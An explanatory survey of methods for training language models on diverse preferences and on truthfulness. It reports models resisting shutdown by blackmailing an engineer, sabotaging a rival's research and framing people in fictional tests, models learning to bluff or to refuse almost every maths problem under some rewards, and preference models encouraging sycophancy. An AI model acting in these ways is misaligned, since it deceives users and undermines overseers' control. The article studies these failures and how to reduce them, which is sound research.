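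The method also needs several labels from each rater, with a record of who gave them. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. Anthropic's public preference data do not identify the raters. According to *MPO* (2025), MaxMin-RLHF also takes a lot of computation because it trains several preference models, and balancing competing goals can make training unstable.

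### A range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping one model but having it predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If raters preferred answer a to answer b, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability much as σ does. A large s means that people's scores for the answer probably differ.

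The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which half the labels reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. They did not give the model this information. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from unrecorded differences between labels. This share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness labels alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53 per cent for both together. The lower combined share showed that the model had detected the conflict between the two sets of labels.

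Developers can use the spread to avoid answers that some raters would strongly dislike, by ranking answers on a low percentile instead of the mean. An answer with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a first percentile of about −1.33. One with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 has a first percentile of 0.03, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

Scoring answers by the first percentile instead of the mean made the preference model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of jailbreaks. The second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, did so for 32 per cent using the mean and 13 per cent using the first percentile. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the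 ordinary model.

However, a spread of scores does not show who disagrees or why. Careless labelling can widen the spread as much as a real conflict of values can. Ranking by a low percentile also penalises any answer that divides people, which could make a model evasive about politics. The experiment combined two sets of instructions, so it did not test whether the method treats groups of people more fairly.

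### Personal preference models

A personal preference model includes the rater, u, among its inputs. Its loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,u)-r(x,y_l,u)\big),$$

so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. The main difficulty is that each person supplies few labels. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, and most chatbot users make none. Developers can share most of the model between users and learn only a few numbers for each, but this works only if people's preferences follow common patterns.

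Another approach skips the personal scores and trains one policy to follow opposing preferences on request. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, collected dilemmas with an answer for each side of a value conflict, such as taking a risk or avoiding it. If p⁺ and p⁻ describe the two preferences and y⁺ and y⁻ are the matching answers, training minimises

$$-\lambda_+\log\pi(y^+\mid x,p^+)-\lambda_-\log\pi(y^-\mid x,p^-).$$

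The weights λ set the importance of each side. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then chose the answer that fitted the stated preference 89 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent. DPO reached 79 per cent when trained on one side, 84 per cent when trained on the other, and 87 per cent when trained on both. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the new method or on including both sides. The prompt can include examples of a user's past choices instead of the stated preference.

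Personal scores avoid choosing between groups, but they encourage models to tell people what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph user profile was enough to make models inappropriately agree with users more often. Wu and Bodhwani add in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

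### Principles chosen by the public

Developers can ask people to agree on the instructions for a judge instead of combining their labels. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive proposals, which left 275.

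Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_g P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

The consensus score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so strong support in one group cannot easily make up for weak support in another. Suppose one of two groups contains 80 per cent of the participants. A statement with 98 per cent support in that group and 70 per cent in the other has 92 per cent support overall, but its consensus score is only 0.69. A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, so only the second would have become a principle.

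"Collective Constitutional AI" compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding, and raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

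However, the public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. People may not want an assistant to hold the same opinions they do, so matching survey answers is an incomplete test of whether a model represents them.

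The process has drawbacks besides the work of recruiting a panel. Researchers had to merge and reword the statements, and the panel did not decide what to do when two principles conflict. The panel also left out people who had never heard of generative AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the approach as a kind of majority rule. The consensus formula gives some protection against being outvoted, but only to groups that the software identifies. People outnumbered within both groups can still lose every vote.

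### Can judge models stand in for missing raters?

All of these methods need information from people who may be hard for developers to recruit. A judge model could supply it cheaply by answering as a member of each group would. Early tests of this approach had mixed results. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues found that models given personal backstories produced answers that correlated with those of matching groups. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers differed greatly from real groups' opinions, even when they told the models which group to represent.

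*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was with people's ratings. When the prompt described no particular person, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Adding a demographic profile moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. This difference appeared only in models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers normally use as judges.

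Models do better when they estimate a group's average than when they play one of its members. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the ratings of at least 50 people from each group. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

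That is useful when the alternative is one or two raters, but it is not very accurate. If a group splits 60–40 on a comment, the average of three to five ratings is typically off by 22 to 28 percentage points. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, where real raters are hardest to find.

Checking such judges requires labels from the groups themselves. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another prefer an option. If the groups are the same size, a model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall split exactly right. Standard checks can also favour the wrong judge. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a test that replaces a person's labels with the judge's and measures whether agreement among raters falls. A judge that ignored the smaller group passed, but one that faithfully copied that group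 rarely did.

Simulated labels may help developers decide where to look for disagreement, but models are often worst at imitating the groups whose labels are missing. If developers count these labels as votes, a minority could seem represented when the votes are only a model's guesses about what its members think.

### When the dispute is about fact

Disputes about fact, such as whether red angers bulls, can arguably be judged by a single standard, because the answer is the same whoever asks and people who ask usually want the truth. PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their values, which they rated 54 on average.

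Methods designed to represent disagreement can do harm when some raters believe a myth. MaxMin-RLHF could treat the believers as a group to protect, however few they are. A personal preference model could reward answers that repeat what they already think. Ranking answers by a low percentile of their ratings could favour a vague answer over a clear correction, because the correction divides raters.

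Publicly chosen principles fit better with a single factual standard, because people who disagree about particular facts can still agree that answers should be accurate. One principle in Huang and colleagues' experiment favoured answers that give information only with high confidence that it is valid. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the one trained on Anthropic's refused to answer.

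Developers still have to decide which disputes are about fact, and many questions mix facts with values. Whether governments should ban bullfighting depends partly on how much the bulls suffer, which evidence can help to establish, and partly on how much weight tradition deserves, which evidence cannot settle. An answer can apply one standard to the evidence and then set out the main views on the questions of value. Wu and Bodhwani call covering the range of views Overton pluralism. They could classify 29 papers by both the aim and the people it concerned. Only four of these studied Overton pluralism, and none of the four tested whether the answers covered the views found within particular countries or social groups.

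## What can replace preferences when the goal is truthfulness?

When a question has a checkable answer, developers can train a model on whether its answer is true instead of whether people like it. They still need a source of truth, such as a reference text, an answer key, or the knowledge a model gained in pretraining. Every such source has gaps, and strong optimisation can produce new kinds of bad answers that the source fails to catch.

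### Preference pairs from fact checks

The smallest change is to keep preference pairs and DPO but have an automated fact checker label the pairs. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this for short biographies and answers to medical questions in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). Human checking would have been slow. In an earlier project they cite, professionals needed about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

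In their method, a model wrote ten biographies of each person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into individual claims, for example that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. A smaller model trained for fact-checking decided whether the person's Wikipedia article supported each claim, and the biography's score was the share of supported claims. The researchers paired up the biographies of each person, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained a model on the pairs with DPO. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the biographies of 296 people yielded up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels.

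Another version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as when Ma was born, and a model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The table shows the average number of claims per biography for versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
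| Imitation of sample answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Meta's chat version, trained on human preferences | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Pairs scored by a model's consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

Training on the Wikipedia scores cut the share of wrong claims by 58 per cent for biographies and 40 per cent for medical answers, compared with the chat version. Training on the consistency scores made errors almost as rare in biographies, but the model also gave far fewer correct facts. A mistake that the model repeats in all 20 answers, such as the myth about bulls, gets a perfect consistency score.

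Because the researchers used the same Wikipedia score for training and evaluation, they also asked people to count an older Llama model's errors. By this count, the share of correct claims rose from 58 to 85 per cent for biographies and from 66 to 84 per cent for medical answers. The gains were therefore not just a result of over-optimising the score. But these people also checked claims against Wikipedia, so they could not have found gaps in the articles themselves.

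Such gaps can reverse a label. Suppose one biography makes ten true claims, seven of which appear in the article, and another makes five claims, four supported by the article and one false. The first scores 70 per cent and the second 80 per cent, so training favours the biography with the error. Tian and colleagues used only people and medical conditions with their own Wikipedia pages, and they acknowledge that the method may not suit subjects without good reference texts.

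A label for a whole answer is also imprecise, because the preferred answer may contain false sentences, and DPO makes those more probable along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) checks each sentence separately and trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to summaries, using several automatic measures because each makes mistakes. Summaries are easier in one respect, since they only need to be checked against the original text.

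### True but selective answers

Scoring an answer by its share of correct claims favours saying less. An answer with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 90 per cent, while an answer whose only claim is correct scores 100. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes this problem in pairs of answers chosen by an automatic fact checker. The more factual answer in a pair tends to be shorter because it leaves out the false statements, so a model trained on these pairs with DPO can learn to write much shorter answers instead of more accurate ones.

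Controlling for length would not solve the whole problem. In the bull example, an assistant could reply that matadors do use a red cape and that people in many cultures associate red with danger. Both statements are true, but the user would still believe the myth. A checker that looks only at what an answer claims cannot penalise what it leaves out. Developers would also need a list, written for each question, of the points a good answer must cover.

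### Rewards for abstaining

A model that doesn't know the answer can still say so, but many rewards discourage this. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability p of being correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance pays. If an error instead costs λ points and abstaining still earns 0, the average reward for answering is

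$$p-\lambda(1-p),$$

which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, answering pays only above 50 per cent confidence, the same threshold as for a confident answer on UltraFeedback's honesty scale. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75 per cent, and at λ = 9 it is 90 per cent.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They trained control models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The control reward always favors guessing, because abstaining scores the same as an error. They used a judge model to check whether each answer matched a reference answer.

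The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, the control reward gives them all the same score, while the three-valued reward scores abstentions higher and so encourages abstaining. When correct answers outnumber errors in a group, the average is above zero, so the three-valued reward discourages abstaining.

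The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could read retrieved documents.

| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Control reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The control reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward halved the errors but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. It also worked on three sets of questions not used for training, and three different judge models gave similar results.

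Some abstentions replaced correct answers. Without retrieved documents, the three-valued reward cut Llama's average error rate across the four sets of questions from 53 to 21 per cent, while its average accuracy fell from 32 to 31 per cent. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the error rate fell from 61 to 13 per cent and accuracy from 23 to 19 per cent.

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which raises the confidence threshold to 75 per cent, and a reward of −0.5, which lowers it to 25 per cent.

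| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend zero because it gave the highest truthfulness score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. But that score is the average of the three-valued reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If a developer considers an abstention half as valuable as a correct answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, about 52 points to 49. How bad an error is compared with an unhelpful answer depends on the use, so the experiment can't determine it. A medical assistant probably needs a higher threshold than one for pub quizzes.

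The method used to check answers matters as much as the reward. When the researchers replaced the judge model with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and got almost none right. A rigid rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and if this happens often enough, the model earns the most reward by abstaining.

Training the model to imitate correct answers worked less well than using the reward. It raised Llama's average error rate from 53 to 75 per cent when the model had no retrieved documents. The researchers suggest that teaching a model to state facts it doesn't know encourages it to make up others. DPO with a fixed set of preference pairs did little better than no training, and the resulting model made errors on 43.7 per cent of CRAG questions. Collecting new pairs after each round of training helped, but errors rose again in the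 fourth round.

### When checkable rewards teach bluffing

A checker can sometimes confirm one verdict but not the other. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with small models that had to decide whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program could confirm, or it could answer "correct", which tests can never prove. The model received b points for any answer of "correct", r points for a working counterexample, and nothing for a counterexample that didn't work.

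When the function has a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples. To a first approximation, honesty should survive training if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

One 3-billion-parameter model started with p = 0.735. At b = 0.3 and r = 0.51, the ratio is 1.25. The table shows this model's verdicts after 100 training steps at several ratios, with one run per ratio.

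| Ratio pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 0.95, the model stopped reporting bugs within 20 steps. At 1.25, its bug reports also fell to zero but later began to recover. The early fall happens because training on correct functions makes the model label buggy ones "correct" more often too. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore replace the 1 in the formula with 1 + κ, where κ measures the strength of this spillover and shrinks as the model's verdicts on correct functions settle. The spillover runs in reverse when the reward for finding bugs is too high, which explains why the model labeled more than half of the correct functions buggy at a ratio of 3.

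Training can also change p. The researchers tested this on logic puzzles about whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs but then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent, because the model got better at the honest task before it stopped attempting it. Honesty collapsed in all four control runs, where the reward for an honest attempt had the same average at the start but was random, so improving at the task could not increase it.

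This suggests giving a large reward for checked answers at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67 per cent honest in three runs after the reward was reduced. In models trained with the smaller reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent.

The collapsed models had become dishonest without losing the relevant knowledge. On the easier puzzles, the researchers fitted a probe to a model's internal activity before training, then applied it to ten collapsed models. When given one puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion did not, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time.

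Abstention creates the opposite risk, because "I don't know" is now the response with a guaranteed reward. The researchers trained a model that could solve about 70 per cent of a set of school maths problems. It kept answering in one run with an error penalty equivalent to about 3 points, but in two runs at about 9 points it ended up refusing almost every problem. In theory, a penalty of 9 still rewards answering when the model is more than 90 per cent confident, and some of the problems were presumably that easy. The penalty may have suppressed answering before the model learned to identify the easy ones. Developers who want a very cautious model may therefore need to raise the penalty gradually.

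All these experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the code experiment deliberately rewarded "correct" without running tests that would have exposed the bug. The exact thresholds may not hold for larger models. They also depend on the algorithm, since the researchers left out a rescaling step that standard GRPO includes.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and publishes the results. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. For the current version, the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

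Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. In December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a lowest rate of 4 per cent, shared by two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, came next at 8 per cent, so a low rate does not require wide knowledge.

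Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so Fable was wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions, more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right.

Fable's guesses may have been reasonable despite these figures, because the hallucination rate leaves out correct guesses. A model that was 80 per cent sure of each answer, and right 80 per cent of the time, would have a rate of 100 per cent if it never abstained. The net score would still reward that model for answering, because the score uses the same values as TruthRL. A user for whom any error would be serious may still prefer one of the Gemini models. Artificial Analysis measures finished products, so its results can't show which training methods caused the differences.

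### Labels from a model's own consistency

Pretrained models already contain a good deal of information about what is true, and developers may be able to extract it without an answer key. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a pretrained model a set of unlabelled claims and searched for the true-or-false labels that fitted together best. Their score for a set of labels is

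$$U = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}) - I.$$

$y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$, and P is the probability the model gives that label, given the other claims and their labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one question as true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could give every claim the same label, because that makes each label easy to predict.

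The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. Otherwise it usually discards the change, and does so more often as the search goes on. The search can correct early mistakes by returning to a claim and relabeling it. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

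They tested the method on TruthfulQA, where the task was to judge whether a proposed answer was true. Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9 per cent accuracy when trained on its own consistent labels, 92.0 per cent with the benchmark's answer key, and 81.9 per cent with labels from GPT-4o. The answer key is a human standard of truth, but not a sample of ordinary raters' choices. The comparison with crowdworkers came from a different task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. On that task, the model reached 68.0 per cent with its own labels and 65.5 per cent with individual crowdworkers' labels, measured against the majority vote of four people. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on consistent labels works better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging truth.

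It is also surprising that the method found the truth, since other sets of labels can be just as consistent. For example, labels that marked every popular belief as true, including the one about bulls, would also be easy to predict from one another. Llama 3.1 70B evidently distinguished true claims from popular ones well enough on this test, but an 8-billion-parameter version did somewhat worse with this method than with the answer key. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and the researchers could not check whether Llama had seen the answers in pretraining.

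*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A set of labels is consistent if a pretrained model can describe it briefly, so searching for consistency favours simple rules over arbitrary ones. The paper classes the full process as semi-supervised even though the search uses no labels, which is fair because the search can only draw on what the model learned earlier, including any errors.

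Wen and colleagues showed a further limit of the method with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The task gave the model no information about this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

They also used a version of the method to label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic preference model, so they do not measure how often either assistant told the truth.

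### Training on advice and reasons

Honesty also concerns what a model does when deception would help it reach a goal, which a list of facts can't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to improve its models' conduct in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials.

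Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Choosing the training examples by their preference-model scores worked even worse. The researchers think these scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, although the actions were equally good in both sets.

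The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. In each conversation, a user described their own ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice based on Claude's constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misbehaviour was 19 times as common when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

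Training on the advice also improved behaviour in a broader automated audit, but training on near-copies of the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than later models. A developer who trains a model on a test for dishonesty can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much more honest.

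Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and in others the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from questions and answers, and invented fewer details. The researchers suspect that a model trained to answer questions about unfamiliar facts may learn that assistants make things up. Llama's errors similarly increased when it imitated answers it didn't know.

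None of this tests whether a model gives correct answers to ordinary factual questions. The researchers also don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. So reasons and principles may help a model stay honest under pressure, but they can't replace accurate rewards.

### Fairness without an answer key

Fact checks can help with one kind of fairness, equal accuracy across dialects. Developers can ask a model the same factual questions in mainstream English and in African American Language, then compare the error rates. The existing answer key works for both versions, and developers could add training where the rates differ.

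Stereotypes are harder to catch this way. A story that makes every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man contains no false claim to penalise. A factual answer can also be slanted even if every statement in it is true, for example when it mentions crime only in connection with one ethnic group.

Questions of value have no reference answer. If a user asks whether governments should ban bullfighting, an answer that lists only the facts on one side would pass a fact check. If the judge marked every opinion as an error, a reward like TruthRL's would teach the model to decline even a request to set out the arguments.

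Consistency-based labels would not be neutral on such questions either, because they come from the pretrained model. Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models favour different values before any preference training. The test with poems about the sun suggests that the method would also miss the views of a group whose preferences the model can't infer.

Wen and colleagues propose having people write the principles and a model then find consistent labels indicating which answer follows each principle better. This would reduce the labelling people have to do, but they would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.
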